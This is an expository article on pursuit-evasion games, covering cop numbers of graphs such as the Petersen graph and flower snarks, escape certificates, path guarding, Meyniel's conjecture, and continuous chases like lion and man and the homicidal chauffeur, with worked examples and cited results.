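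If *k* is at least the cop number, the pursuers can catch the agent from any starting state, so the agent's winning region is empty. Pursuers who don't start in the winning placement can walk to it, wait until all of them have arrived, and then begin the chase, wherever the agent is by then. When *k* is below the cop number, the starting state still matters. For example, a ring of six cells has cop number two, but a single pursuer catches an agent that starts beside it.

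### Proving that the agent can escape

The backward marking from the first section can show that *k* pursuers are too few on one particular network. To prove it for infinitely many networks at once, mathematicians use a certificate that Ghai (2026) sets out in *The cop number of the flower snarks, and the generalized Petersen graphs*. Say that a pursuer threatens a vertex if it is on that vertex or next to it. A position records where the pursuers and the agent are when the pursuers are about to move. The certificate is a set *S* of positions with three properties:

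- **Placement.** However the pursuers place themselves, the agent has a starting vertex that gives a position in *S*.
- **Safety.** In no position in *S* does a pursuer threaten the agent.
- **Closure.** From any position in *S*, whatever the pursuers do next, the agent has a reply that leads back into *S*.

An agent with such a set *S* can evade *k* pursuers forever. The placement property gives it a starting vertex where no pursuer threatens it, so the pursuers cannot reach it on their next move. By closure, it then has a reply that returns play to *S*, where again no pursuer threatens it. The same argument applies on every later turn, so *c*(*G*) is greater than *k*.

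On the ring of six cells with one pursuer, the safe positions are those at distance 2 or 3, and together they form such a set. A certificate can be smaller than the winning region, since it only needs enough safe positions for the agent to keep evading capture. It also works as a shield that permits the agent any move leading into *S*.

Aigner and Fromme used this kind of argument to prove that a network's cop number is at least its minimum degree *d* if its girth is at least five. The minimum degree is the smallest number of neighbours that any vertex has, and the girth is the length of the shortest cycle.

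To prove it, take *d* − 1 pursuers and let *S* contain every position in which none of them threatens the agent. Safety holds by definition. For closure, suppose that the agent is on vertex *r* and that the pursuers have just moved from a position in *S*, so none of them has reached *r*. Suppose also that a pursuer on vertex *c* now threatens two neighbours of *r*, *x* and *y*. If *c* is *x* or *y*, then *r*, *x* and *y* form a triangle. Otherwise, *r*, *x*, *c* and *y* form a cycle of length four. The network has no cycles that short, so each pursuer threatens at most one neighbour of *r*. Together they threaten at most *d* − 1 neighbours, and *r* has at least *d*, so the agent can move to an unthreatened one. The same count proves placement, because any vertex without a pursuer has a neighbour that no pursuer threatens, and the agent can start there.

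The Petersen graph is a standard example of a network that takes three pursuers. It has five outer vertices joined in a ring and five inner vertices, with each set numbered 0 to 4. Each outer vertex is linked to the inner vertex with the same number, and each inner vertex is also linked to the inner vertices two places away on either side. Two pursuers fail because every vertex has three neighbours and the shortest cycle has length five. Three succeed if they start on outer vertex 0 and inner vertices 2 and 3. The pursuer on outer vertex 0 covers, by occupying it or being one move away, outer vertices 0, 1 and 4 and inner vertex 0. The one on inner vertex 2 adds outer vertex 2 and inner vertices 2 and 4, and the one on inner vertex 3 adds outer vertex 3 and inner vertices 1 and 3. Together they cover all ten vertices, so a pursuer catches the agent on the first move.

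On this network, even if the agent can evade every pair of pursuers, it may not be safe from all of them together. If three pursuers share a vertex two steps from the agent, the agent can evade any two of them forever, but all three together are certain to catch it.

### A certificate for networks with short cycles

The counting argument fails on networks with triangles or four-cycles, where one pursuer can threaten two of the agent's exits at once. In November 2026 Ghai found certificates for two families of such networks, both of them generalized Petersen graphs. The graph GP(*n*, *k*) has *n* outer vertices in a ring and *n* inner vertices. Each inner vertex is linked to its matching outer vertex and to the inner vertices *k* places away in both directions. The Petersen graph is GP(5, 2).

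Ball and colleagues had already shown that four pursuers are enough on every generalized Petersen graph GP(*n*, *k*). Morris, Runte and Skelton conjectured in 2022 that the only ones with cop number two are the graphs GP(*n*, 1) and four small exceptions: GP(6, 2), GP(8, 2), GP(9, 3) and GP(12, 3). For *k* of at least 2, cycles shorter than five occur only when *n* is 3*k* or 4*k*, where the inner vertices form separate triangles or four-cycles, respectively. On all other graphs with *k* at least 2, Aigner and Fromme's bound already shows that two pursuers are not enough.

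An agent on one of those inner vertices has two inner exits and one exit along the spoke. It is in trouble if one pursuer can cover both inner exits while the other covers the spoke. Ghai's safe set therefore has two rules:

- No pursuer threatens the agent.
- If the agent is on an inner vertex, it is not the case that one pursuer is a single move from covering both inner exits while the other is a single move from covering the outer exit.

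Under these rules, an agent on an inner vertex moves along the spoke if its outer end is free. If a pursuer has just covered that end, the second rule ensures that the other pursuer was not in a position to cover both inner exits, and a case analysis shows that at least one of those exits leads to another position in the safe set. This works for every *k* of at least 4, but GP(12, 4) needs extra exclusions because it is small enough for some of the relevant vertices to coincide. For that graph, Ghai excluded eight further pairs of pursuer positions for each inner vertex the agent might occupy and checked all 300 placements of the two pursuers directly, which completed the proof of the conjecture.

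A certificate only has to lie inside the winning region, so it could leave out many positions from which the agent can win. Ghai compared this certificate with an exhaustive computation for every *k* up to 40 and found that it was exactly the set of positions from which the agent can evade two pursuers. The largest of these networks has 320 vertices and over 16 million positions, and the two rules above classify all of them correctly. On these networks, a shield based on the safe set would never forbid a move unnecessarily.

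Ghai also verified the escape result in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. The verification covers all values of *n* and *k*, which exhaustive search could not check. It does not cover the claim that two pursuers win on the listed exceptions, which rests on hand proofs and computer searches.

### How pursuers build a trap

Pursuers usually win by shrinking the part of the network where the agent can move safely until none is left. A pursuer guards a set of vertices if, after some preparation, it can catch any agent that enters the set. To survive, the agent must stay out of the guarded set, which confines it to one of the connected pieces that remain when the set is removed from the network. The other pursuers then chase it within that smaller piece. This method is powerful because a single pursuer can guard a shortest path of any length. Bose, Esperet and colleagues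 (2026) build on the method in *Cops and robber in graphs with bounded vertex cover number* and credit the result about shortest paths to Aigner and Fromme.

Let the path through the vertices *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ be a shortest route between its ends. If the agent is *i* steps from *p*₀, its shadow is the vertex *p*ᵢ, or *p*ₘ if *i* is larger than *m*. A move by the agent changes its distance from *p*₀ by at most one, so the shadow also moves by at most one vertex. The pursuer walks along the path towards the shadow and eventually lands on it, because the path is finite and the shadow cannot jump over the pursuer. From then on the pursuer follows the shadow.

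Suppose the agent now steps onto the path at *p*ⱼ. Because the path is a shortest route, the agent is exactly *j* steps from *p*₀, so its shadow is on the same vertex as the agent. The pursuer was on the shadow before this move, so it is at most one step away and catches the agent on its next move. If the path were not a shortest route, this could fail, because the agent might take a shortcut and reach a distant part of the path before the pursuer.

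On the ring of six cells, a shortest path between two opposite cells contains four cells. One pursuer guards all four, which leaves the agent only two cells, and a second pursuer catches it there.

Aigner and Fromme used path guards to prove that three pursuers can catch an agent on any connected planar network, meaning one that can be drawn on a flat sheet without any edges crossing. Two pursuers guard two paths with the same end points, which together form a closed loop around the agent's territory. The third pursuer picks another path between those end points that runs through the territory, choosing the shortest one so that it can guard it. The new path divides the territory, and the part containing the agent is bordered by the new path and only one of the old ones. The pursuer guarding the other old path is then free to repeat the manoeuvre. Each repetition removes at least one vertex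 from the agent's territory, so the chase must end in capture. The full proof also deals with the opening moves and with paths that touch each other.

This argument works only if the network is planar. If edges could cross, the agent might leave its part of the territory along an edge that crosses the new path. The bound of three cannot be lowered. The corners and edges of a regular dodecahedron form a planar network in which every vertex has three neighbours and the shortest cycles are pentagons, so two pursuers fail there for the same reason as on the Petersen graph.

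### The rolling wall

Pursuers can also build barriers by standing still. Ghai's example is the flower snark *J*ₙ, a network of *n* columns arranged in a ring, where *n* is odd. Each column has a hub linked to three other vertices, which are linked to their counterparts in the neighbouring columns. These links form three strands around the ring, two of which swap places at one point. Flower snarks are not planar, so the bound for planar networks does not apply. If *n* is at least 5, every vertex has three neighbours and the girth is at least five, so two pursuers cannot win.

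Ghai proved that three can. A pursuer on a hub threatens its entire column, and every edge either stays within a column or joins two neighbouring columns. The agent therefore cannot pass a column whose hub a pursuer occupies. The "rolling wall" strategy uses this as follows:

1. All three pursuers start on the hub of column 0. One stays there for the whole game as the back wall. Another is the front wall, and the third is the mover.
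2. The mover walks to the hub of the next column after the front wall. Both walls stand still meanwhile, so the agent cannot leave the columns between them without stepping next to a pursuer.
3. If the agent is in the column that the mover reaches, the mover catches it. Otherwise the mover becomes the new front wall, and the old front wall becomes the mover.
4. The pursuers repeat steps 2 and 3. The agent's territory shrinks by one column each time, and it is gone by the time the front wall has travelled round the ring.

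The strategy is simple but slow. With 41 columns it can take 159 moves, while three pursuers who play perfectly need at most 18. But it works on any connected network that divides into a similar ring of columns, each with one vertex that is next to all the others in its column. Only one pursuer moves per turn, so the strategy also works under a stricter rule that requires this. In August 2026, an AI-generated entry on the website ProbXiv had already given the answer of three for flower snarks, using a similar strategy. Ghai extended the result to even *n* and to the stricter rule, and verified in Lean that the cop number is three for every *n* of at least 5.

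### What this means for a maze

A maze on a single floor is planar if the players move only between cells that share a side. Three pursuers who are as fast as the agent, see everything and play their best can therefore catch it from any starting position. No shield can prevent this, because the winning region is empty. The maze stays planar even with a side tunnel like the one in Pac-Man, because the tunnel's two mouths are on the outer wall and you can draw it around the outside of the maze without crossing anything.

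A maze without loops needs only one pursuer, because the agent eventually runs into a dead end. An open rectangular grid needs two, which follows from a formula by Maamoun and Meyniel cited in *Cop numbers for subclasses of partial cubes* (2026). Adding walls can change that number but cannot raise it above three.

Bridges and underpasses can raise the number of pursuers needed further, because they let passages cross. A network's genus, *g*, is the smallest number of handles a surface needs for the network to fit on it without crossings. Each bridge adds at most one to *g*. Bose and colleagues report a proof by Bowler, Erde, Lehner and Pitz that (4*g* + 10)/3 pursuers are always enough. A maze with one bridge therefore needs at most four pursuers, and one with ten bridges needs at most sixteen. The true numbers may be much lower, since graph theorists conjecture that the number needed grows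 roughly with the square root of *g*.

The conclusion about mazes depends on the rules of the game, and several of them often fail in practice:

- **Speed.** A path guard keeps up because the agent's shadow moves at most one vertex a turn. If the agent can move two vertices a turn, the shadow can outrun the guard, and the proof no longer works.
- **Simultaneous movement.** All three pursuers may move on each of their turns. If only one may move, a guard cannot follow the shadow while a teammate is walking. According to Filtser, Karol and colleagues (2026) in *Induced-Minor-Free Graphs Admit a Star-Based Separator of Size Õ(√n)*, nobody knows whether any fixed number of pursuers is enough for every planar network under this restriction.
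- **Access.** The pursuers can go wherever the agent can, and every passage works in both directions. A gap that only the agent fits through could give it a permanent refuge.
- **Information.** The pursuers always know where the agent is.
- **Time.** The theorem promises capture eventually, but the agent's task may be finished before then. A robot that needs two minutes to reach a locked room might have a hard guarantee for those two minutes even though it has none for an endless chase.

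A wider definition of capture does not help the agent. If a pursuer wins by coming within two cells of the agent, three pursuers are still enough, because they can use the same strategy and will win sooner.

### Networks that need many pursuers

Without a restriction such as planarity, the cop number can be arbitrarily large. Gupta, Pradhan and Swain (2026) survey restrictions that keep it small in *Cop number of P_k-free graphs without a claw or a fork*. One restriction forbids long paths without shortcuts, which are paths where edges join only consecutive vertices. Joret and colleagues proved that *k* − 2 pursuers are enough if a network contains no such path with *k* vertices, for *k* at least 3.

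No one knows how fast the cop number can grow with the number of vertices, *n*. In 1985 Henri Meyniel conjectured that there is a constant *D* such that *D*√*n* pursuers are enough on every connected network with *n* vertices. In their survey *Meyniel's conjecture on the cop number*, Baird and Bonato (2013) call this one of the deepest open problems about the cop number and remark that mathematicians largely ignored it for over twenty years. Filtser and colleagues still described it as a conjecture in November 2026.

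The proven bounds are a long way from the conjecture. In 2011 Lu and Peng, and independently Scott and Sudakov, showed that the cop number is at most

*n* / 2^((1 − o(1))√(log *n*)),

where the logarithm is to base 2 and o(1) stands for a quantity that approaches zero as *n* grows. Ignoring that quantity, the formula gives about 45,000 pursuers for a network with a million vertices, whose square root is only 1,000. Nobody has proved even that the cop number is bounded by a constant times *n* to some fixed power below 1. Bonato, in *Cops and Robbers*, writes that an exponent of 0.99999999 would already be a major breakthrough.

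If the conjecture is true, its bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor, because some networks need about √*n* pursuers. The standard examples come from finite projective planes. A projective plane of order *q* has *q*² + *q* + 1 points and equally many lines. Every line contains *q* + 1 points, every point lies on *q* + 1 lines, and any two points share exactly one line. Such planes exist whenever *q* is prime. The corresponding network has a vertex for every point and every line, and an edge between each point and each line that contains it.

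Each vertex of this network has *q* + 1 neighbours. Every edge joins a point to a line, so all cycles have even length. A cycle of length four would need two points that lie together on two different lines, but any two points of the plane share only one line. The girth is therefore at least six, and Aigner and Fromme's bound shows that *q* pursuers cannot win. Since *n* is 2(*q*² + *q* + 1), the required number is close to the square root of *n*/2. For *q* = 31, the network has 1,986 vertices and an agent can evade 31 pursuers forever.

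Random networks seem easier to deal with than networks in general. Dias do Couto (2026), in *On Meyniel's conjecture in random hypergraphs*, recounts that Prałat and Wormald proved the conjecture for random networks with slightly more edges than they need to be connected, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows. In their proof, the pursuers surround the agent rather than guard paths. The pursuers spread out in advance, and the agent then chooses its starting vertex. The pursuers can close a ring around the agent in time if each vertex exactly *r* steps from the agent can be assigned a different pursuer who starts at most *r* + 1 steps from that vertex. They get the extra step because they move first and only need to be next to the vertex before the agent arrives.

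A street map is planar apart from its bridges and tunnels, so these results suggest that a small team of pursuers can trap an agent that moves through the streets one junction at a time. The designer of a computer network can connect machines almost arbitrarily, and may be able to create a layout where an agent can evade many pursuers. The designer has to compute whether a particular layout allows this.

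### Pursuers who cannot see far

So far the pursuers have always known where the agent was. Bašić and colleagues study pursuers who see the agent only when it is within *l* steps of one of them, while the agent still sees everything. They prove that, for every *l* of at least 1, it can take arbitrarily many more pursuers to be sure of catching the agent than to be sure of seeing it.

For a range of two steps or more, this follows from an earlier result by Bonato and Burgess, who showed that networks in which any two vertices are at most two steps apart can have arbitrarily high cop numbers. One pursuer sees all of such a network from any vertex, but catching the agent still takes a large team. The same gap between seeing and catching the agent also occurs in less compact networks. Bašić and colleagues attach a long dead-end passage to a compact network and start the pursuer at the far end.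 The pursuer walks down the passage, checking that the agent is not hiding there, and sees the rest of the network when it reaches the other end.

A range of one step requires a more elaborate construction. For any *k* of at least 2, the network has 2*k* central vertices, all joined to one another, and each is also joined to every vertex in its own outer cluster. On this network, *k* pursuers are enough to find the agent. They start on half of the central vertices, from which they can see half of the clusters, then move in one step to the other central vertices, from which they can see the rest.

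Catching the agent takes 2*k* pursuers. Bašić and colleagues arrange the links between clusters so that the agent has 2*k* routes into each of the other clusters, and a pursuer in the outer part of the network can block at most one of them. Against 2*k* − 1 pursuers, the agent can always stay where it is or find an open route, even if the pursuers can see the entire network. It is still unknown whether capture can require more than twice as many pursuers as a sighting when the range is one step.

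Poor sight can also raise the number of pursuers needed to guarantee capture far above the cop number. But the standard definition of the number needed assumes that the agent knows in advance everything the pursuers will do. A real agent lacks this foresight, so if there are at least as many pursuers as the cop number, they may catch it by guessing correctly. Bašić and colleagues note that the number needed to catch such an agent eventually is just the ordinary cop number. An agent hiding from three short-sighted pursuers in a single-floor maze may therefore survive for a long time, but it cannot be certain of surviving.

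## When can pursuers trap an agent in open space?

In an open plane, whether pursuers can catch an equally fast agent depends on where they all start, because the agent can run in any direction indefinitely. In a single-floor maze, three pursuers can catch such an agent from any starting position, because the walls limit where it can run.

Boris Pshenichnyi proved in 1976 that pursuers can force a capture exactly when the agent starts in the interior of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In the plane, this is the region inside a rubber band pulled tight around the pursuers. The result assumes that every player is a point, that all have the same top speed and can turn instantly, that everyone sees everyone else, and that a pursuer captures the agent only by reaching its exact position. Abrahamsen, Holm and colleagues credit the same result to Rado and Rado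 and to Janković in *Escaping an Infinitude of Lions* (2020).

Under these rules, two pursuers can never force a capture because their convex hull is a line segment, which has no interior. Forcing a capture takes at least three pursuers in the plane and at least four in three-dimensional space. As on the Petersen graph, an agent inside the triangle formed by three pursuers can evade any two of them, but all three together can capture it.

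### The escape run

If the agent is not in the interior of the hull, some straight line through its position has no pursuers on one side. The agent runs at full speed towards that side, at right angles to the line.

Let the top speed be 1 and take a pursuer that starts at distance *d* from the agent. After time *t*, the agent has moved a distance *t* directly away from the line. The pursuer started on the line or behind it, so the agent is at least √(*d*² + *t*²) from the pursuer's starting point. The pursuer has moved at most *t*, so it is still at least √(*d*² + *t*²) − *t* from the agent. This distance is always positive, and the argument applies to every pursuer at once.

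If an agent is on an edge of the hull, between two pursuers, and other pursuers are behind it, its only safe action is to run straight out at full speed. If it runs more slowly or at a slant, the pursuers at the ends of the edge can run straight out and leave it inside the hull. A shield for this game can therefore let the agent act freely until the pursuers are about to surround it, but must then force it to leave.

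The margin can become very small. If *d* is 10 metres and the agent and pursuers all move at 1 metre per second, a pursuer that cuts across can be within half a metre after 100 seconds. This matters for real machines because they have a size, but not if capture requires contact between points. If a pursuer can capture the agent from any distance up to *r*, the trap grows to the convex hull of the discs of radius *r* around the pursuers. Even two pursuers can then catch an agent between them.

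### Parallel pursuit

If the agent is inside the hull, the pursuers can win by parallel pursuit, in which each pursuer keeps its line of sight to the agent pointing in the same direction. A pursuer does this by copying the agent's velocity and using whatever speed it has left to move along the line of sight. If the agent moves at speed *u*, at an angle θ to the direction of the pursuer, the gap between them shrinks at the rate

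*s* = *u* cos θ + √(1 − *u*² sin² θ).

*k-Capture in Multiagent Pursuit Evasion, or the Lion and the Hyenas* (Bopardikar and Suri, 2011) uses this formula in a turn-based version of the game. When the agent runs at full speed, pursuers ahead of it close in at a rate of 2 cos θ, while those to the side or behind stay at the same distance.

For an agent in the interior of the hull, every direction leads at least partly towards some pursuer. There is an angle β, less than 90 degrees, such that some pursuer is always within β of the agent's course. Since the lines of sight never turn, β stays the same throughout the chase and the agent never leaves the hull. At every moment, the gap between the agent and at least one pursuer shrinks at a rate of cos β or more, and no other gap grows. The sum of the gaps therefore cannot stay positive forever, so the agent is eventually caught.

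Suppose three pursuers stand 10 metres from the agent, spaced 120 degrees apart, and everyone can run at 1 metre per second. The agent tries to escape by running midway between two of them. Each of the two is 60 degrees off its course, so its distance to each shrinks by 2 cos 60° = 1 metre per second. Both reach it after 10 seconds, while the third is still 10 metres behind.

The agent can last longer by changing direction, but not forever. Some pursuer is always within 60 degrees of its course, and the gap between them shrinks by at least 1 metre per second whatever the agent's speed. The three gaps total 30 metres at the start, so a pursuer catches the agent within 30 seconds. If we count all three pursuers' movement instead of one at a time, the total shrinks by at least √3 (about 1.73) metres per second, and the limit falls to 17.3 seconds.

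The agent can get arbitrarily close to that limit. It first runs at 30 degrees to the direction of one pursuer, with the others at 90 and 150 degrees, so that only the first gap shrinks. After nearly 5.8 seconds, just before that gap closes, it turns and does the same with the second gap, and then the third.

Pursuers who run straight at the agent may never catch it. *A Family of Switching Pursuit Strategies for a Multi-Pursuer Single-Evader Game* (2024) shows that this becomes a winning strategy if two of them switch to the best two-pursuer strategy as soon as they are in a position to win with it. Parallel pursuit needs no switch, but each pursuer has to know the agent's velocity at every instant.

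### When one pursuer is not enough to make the capture

Bopardikar and Suri study an agent that only *k* pursuers arriving together can capture, and that destroys any smaller group that reaches it. They replace the convex hull with the *k*-hull. A point belongs to the *k*-hull if every line through it has at least *k* pursuers on each side, counting any on the line itself. For *k* = 1 this is the ordinary convex hull. For *k* = 2 the plane version needs at least five pursuers. If five pursuers stand at the corners of a regular pentagon, the 2-hull is the smaller pentagon enclosed by the diagonals.

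The pursuers can force such a capture exactly when the agent is in the interior of the *k*-hull. Otherwise, some line through the agent has fewer than *k* pursuers on one side, and the agent can escape by running towards that side, because the pursuers behind it never catch up and there are too few ahead to capture it.

If the agent is in the interior, the pursuers have to arrive together, so the closest ones hold their distance while the others catch up. Once at least *k* are equally close and the agent moves towards *k* of these, those *k* close in by the same amount. Throughout, each pursuer keeps its line of sight to the agent pointing in the same direction. Bopardikar and Suri prove that this takes at most *n*(1 + *D*/cos β)² turns, where *n* is the number of pursuers, *D* is the largest initial gap measured in steps, and β is now the angle within which at least *k* pursuers always lie.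 The bound is very loose. For the three pursuers in the example above, with *k* = 1 and steps of 1 metre, it gives 1,323 turns.

### Keeping the agent surrounded

Pursuers can do without the agent's velocity if they are faster than it is. Patra, Surve and colleagues (2026), in *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies*, give a strategy that needs only everyone's positions and the agent's top speed:

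1. While the agent is in the interior of the hull, every pursuer runs straight at it.
2. When the agent reaches an edge of the hull, the two pursuers at the ends of that edge veer outwards, just enough to carry the edge along as fast as the agent can run. The other pursuers keep running straight at the agent.

The agent stays inside the hull until one pursuer comes within the capture radius *r*. If the pursuers run at speed 1 and the agent at no more than μ, capture takes at most

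(average initial gap − *r*) / (1 − μ).

With the three pursuers 10 metres away and a capture radius of 1 metre, capture is guaranteed within 18 seconds if the agent moves at half their speed, and within 90 seconds if it moves at nine tenths of their speed. In simulations with an agent at 70% of the pursuers' speed, the strategy caught every moving agent within 1.25 seconds, well under the guaranteed limit of 3.1 seconds.

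The result assumes that the agent starts inside the hull, that all pursuers have the same speed and capture radius, and that the agent's top speed is strictly lower than theirs. For one step of the mathematics, Patra and colleagues also assume that the agent's velocity changes continuously. If the agent is as fast as the pursuers, they can still keep it surrounded by running straight out from any edge of the hull it reaches, but the proof of capture no longer works. The model does not include noise, delays or collisions between the pursuers.

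A slower agent has no guarantee of lasting safety even against one such pursuer, because the pursuer can run straight at it and close the gap at a rate of at least 1 − μ.

### One pursuer in a closed arena

Walls help the pursuers because an agent fleeing in a straight line eventually reaches one. Richard Rado's lion and man problem puts one pursuer and one equally fast agent in a closed disc. For years mathematicians believed that the pursuer wins by staying on the radius that joins the centre to the agent. This does work if the pursuer starts at the centre and the agent runs along the wall. While the agent covers a quarter of the circumference, the pursuer follows a semicircle with half the disc's diameter and meets the agent at the end.

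In 1952 Abram Besicovitch showed that the agent should stay away from the wall. Bollobás, Leader and Walters (2009) describe his strategy in *Lion and Man*. The agent runs in a sequence of straight legs. It starts each leg at right angles to the line from the centre to its position, heading into the half of the arena that does not contain the pursuer. Each leg is a short escape run from the hull, so the pursuer cannot catch the agent during any leg.

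The legs must also keep the agent inside the arena. If the agent starts a leg of length *t* at distance *R* from the centre, it ends the leg at distance √(*R*² + *t*²), by Pythagoras' theorem. The squares of the leg lengths must therefore have a finite sum, but the lengths must add up to infinity so that the run never ends. Lengths proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions.

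For example, suppose the arena has a radius of 10 metres and the agent starts 5 metres from the centre. It runs at 1 metre per second in legs of 5, 5/2, 5/3 metres and so on. The agent stays within 8.2 metres of the centre, and the pursuer never reaches it. But after one minute the legs are less than a tenth of a millimetre long.

No machine can run like this, and in the disc the strategy fails against even one pursuer with a capture radius above zero. According to *Lion and Man Game in Compact Spaces* (2016), a pursuer who runs straight at the agent gets within any positive distance of it, in a disc and in a broad class of other bounded spaces. The gap stays constant only while the agent runs directly away. An agent that did so almost all the time would run in nearly a straight line and hit the wall, so it has to keep turning, and each turn shrinks the gap.

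The pursuer also wins if the players take turns. In Sgall's strategy for this version, the pursuer picks a fixed point behind itself and returns on every turn to the line between that point and the agent. The square of its distance from the point, measured in steps, grows by at least one each turn. The size of the arena limits this distance, so the pursuer must eventually catch the agent. *Two-Dimensional Pursuit-Evasion in a Compact Domain with Piecewise Analytic Boundary* (2015) extends the strategy to a class of domains that includes polygons without holes. It shows that capture takes at most the square of the domain's diameter in turns, or 400 turns for an arena 20 steps across.

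Bopardikar and Suri point out that the turn-based and continuous versions differ because capture in the turn-based game corresponds to coming within a small distance in the continuous one. A designer who divides time into steps therefore gives the pursuer a capture radius, even if the real pursuer has none.

### Two pursuers in a closed arena

If capture requires exact contact, the agent can escape one pursuer in a disc but not two. Bollobás and colleagues cite a theorem by Croft that the minimum number of pursuers needed to catch the agent in an *n*-dimensional ball is *n*, so a three-dimensional ball requires three.

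Parallel pursuit helps explain the result for the disc. An agent running at full speed from two such pursuers can keep both gaps from shrinking only by moving away from, or at right angles to, each of them. The pursuers can adjust early on so that their lines of sight to the agent are not parallel, and then all of these directions lead partly the same way, say north. The wall prevents the agent from going north forever, and coming back south shrinks the gap to at least one pursuer. With only one pursuer, the safe directions include two opposite ones, so the agent can run back and forth without the gap shrinking. If a pursuer's course would take it through the wall, it moves to the nearest point inside instead.

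Obstacles can help the agent. Littlewood asked whether two pursuers can always catch an agent in a bounded area with lakes that nobody can cross. *Best Laid Plans of Lions and Men* (2017) shows that they cannot always do so, by constructing a region with polygonal holes in which the agent can survive forever.

In continuous time it is also harder to prove that no guarantee exists. In the finite turn-based games of the first section, exactly one side has a winning strategy. Bollobás and colleagues construct spaces in which the agent and the pursuer both have one, and another in which neither the agent nor a team of two pursuers does. Both sides can have a winning strategy because each strategy reacts instantly to the other player's path, and there may be no pair of paths in which both players follow their strategies. If the agent's winning strategy commits it to each move for some positive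 length of time, the pursuer cannot also have one. Besicovitch's strategy does this, so a single pursuer has no winning strategy in the disc.

### A faster agent

An agent with even a slight speed advantage can escape from inside the hull. In *A problem of evasion from many pursuers* (1976), Felix Chernousko proved that such an agent can evade any finite number of slower pursuers in open space. *Evasion Differential Game of a Faster Evader from Multiple Pursuers* (Ibragimov and Tursunaliev, 2026) gives a new strategy that works in any number of dimensions and from any starting positions. Abrahamsen and colleagues show that in the plane the agent can evade even an infinite sequence of pursuers, including one starting at every point with rational coordinates, as long as none starts where the agent does.

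Abrahamsen and colleagues build their strategy one pursuer at a time. The agent runs directly away from the first pursuer, using only part of its speed advantage. To avoid the second, it places closely spaced milestones along that path and runs towards them a little faster than before. If the second pursuer gets in the way, the agent circles it at a tiny distance until it can head for the next milestone without getting closer to the pursuer. The extra speed makes up for the detour. The agent then uses this new path as the basis for avoiding a third pursuer, with even smaller detours, and repeats the process for each additional pursuer. It can work out each short step from the current positions, so it does not need to foresee the pursuers' moves.

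Since the detours have to be small, the agent may pass very close to the pursuers. For each finite group of pursuers, this strategy maintains some minimum distance, and Abrahamsen and colleagues note that the agent still wins if the players are discs small enough to fit within it. The proof does not cover larger discs, and with enough pursuers no strategy can guarantee escape. Suppose 32 pursuers, each with a capture radius of 1 metre, are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 10 metres around the agent. Neighbours are just under 2 metres apart, so their capture discs overlap and leave no gap. If all of them walk inwards at 1 metre per second, they catch the agent within 9 seconds, however fast it is.

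A speed advantage helps less when the agent has it over only some of the pursuers. In *To the problem of Chernous'ko*, Petrov and Shchelchkov (2012) consider an agent confined to a convex region with flat sides and chased by both slower and equally fast pursuers. They derive conditions under which the slower pursuers do not affect whether the agent can escape. Under these conditions, a designer needs to count only the pursuers that are as fast as the agent.

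### Pursuers that cannot turn sharply

The results so far assume that the agent and pursuers can turn instantly, which cars and aircraft cannot do. Limiting how sharply the agent can turn helps the pursuers. Croft showed that one pursuer catches an equally fast agent in the disc if the agent's path cannot bend more sharply than some fixed limit, which rules out the corners in Besicovitch's escape path.

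An agent can sometimes escape a faster pursuer if the pursuer's turning is limited. The standard example is the homicidal chauffeur, a game that Rufus Isaacs introduced in 1951 (Becker and Garcia, 2018, *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*). A driver tries to run down a pedestrian in an endless, empty car park. The car moves at constant speed and has a fixed minimum turning radius. The pedestrian is slower but can change direction instantly.

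Robertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, describes the chase as it would look on a radar screen fixed to the car. The area just ahead of the car is dangerous. The areas around the centres of its two tightest turning circles are safe for the moment, because the car cannot turn sharply enough to reach them. The pedestrian therefore lets the car come close, then dodges sideways into one of these areas, and the car has to drive away and try again.

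Whether the dodge always works depends on two ratios. Let γ be the pedestrian's speed divided by the car's, and β the capture radius divided by the car's minimum turning radius. Merz (1971), in *The Homicidal Chauffeur*, derives the boundary between the two outcomes:

β = γ arcsin γ + √(1 − γ²) − 1.

If β is larger than the right-hand side, the car can catch the pedestrian from any starting position. If β is smaller, the pedestrian is safe forever unless it starts in a limited region in front of the car, where it is too late to dodge. The formula applies when β² + γ² is less than 1.

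| Pedestrian's speed as a share of the car's | Largest capture radius at which dodging can work, as a share of the turning radius |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 34% |

If a car has a turning radius of 6 metres and hits anyone within 0.9 metres of its centre, β is 0.15, and a pedestrian needs at least 54% of the car's speed to be guaranteed to escape. At 20 kilometres per hour, the car can always run down a pedestrian whose top speed is 10 kilometres per hour, but a pedestrian who can reach 11 can escape by starting far enough away.

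Merz calls the edge of the dangerous region a barrier. The time to capture jumps as the pedestrian's position crosses it, sometimes from a few seconds to infinity. A pedestrian on the barrier can stay safe only by running in one particular direction, like the agent on an edge of the hull. Away from the barrier, the best strategies are complicated. An earlier solution to the game proved incomplete, and Merz found that the full solution takes more than twenty different forms, depending on the two ratios. For most games with more vehicles or more realistic motion, designers have to compute the winning region numerically.

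The pedestrian's guarantee of safety against the chauffeur also holds only for one car, because a second car can drive through the turning circle where the pedestrian avoids the first.

A pursuer with a large enough capture radius doesn't need a complicated strategy. Patra, Jha and Hota (2026), in *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies*, give a steering rule that uses only the distance to the agent and the angle by which the pursuer is off course. The turn rate is

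*v* sin α / ρ + *k*α,

where *v* is the pursuer's speed, ρ the distance, α the angle and *k* a constant that the designer sets. The first term cancels the turning of the line of sight that the pursuer's own motion causes, and the second turns the pursuer towards the agent. They prove that the rule catches every sufficiently slow agent, without knowing how fast it is or where it is heading.

The proof requires the capture radius to be larger than the pursuer's minimum turning radius, so that the agent cannot avoid capture by staying inside the pursuer's turning circle. In the main simulation, the capture radius was 2.5 times the minimum turning radius, and the agent moved at 40% of the pursuer's speed. The pursuer started facing almost directly away from the agent but caught it within 1.61 seconds in every case. The best possible pursuit took 0.78 seconds, but it required the pursuer to turn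 at its maximum rate and then abruptly straighten.

### Conditions for a guarantee

The table lists when the agent can guarantee its safety forever. Unless otherwise noted, all players turn instantly and see everything, and the agent starts uncaptured.

| Agent's speed compared with the pursuers' | Space | Capture radius | Pursuers | Is the guarantee realizable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | open plane or disc | zero or more | 1 or more | no |
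| Slower | open plane | above zero | 1, with limited turning | yes if the capture radius is below Merz's boundary and the agent starts outside the barrier |
| Equal | open plane | zero | 1 or 2 | yes |
| Equal | open plane | zero | 3 or more | only from outside the interior of their convex hull |
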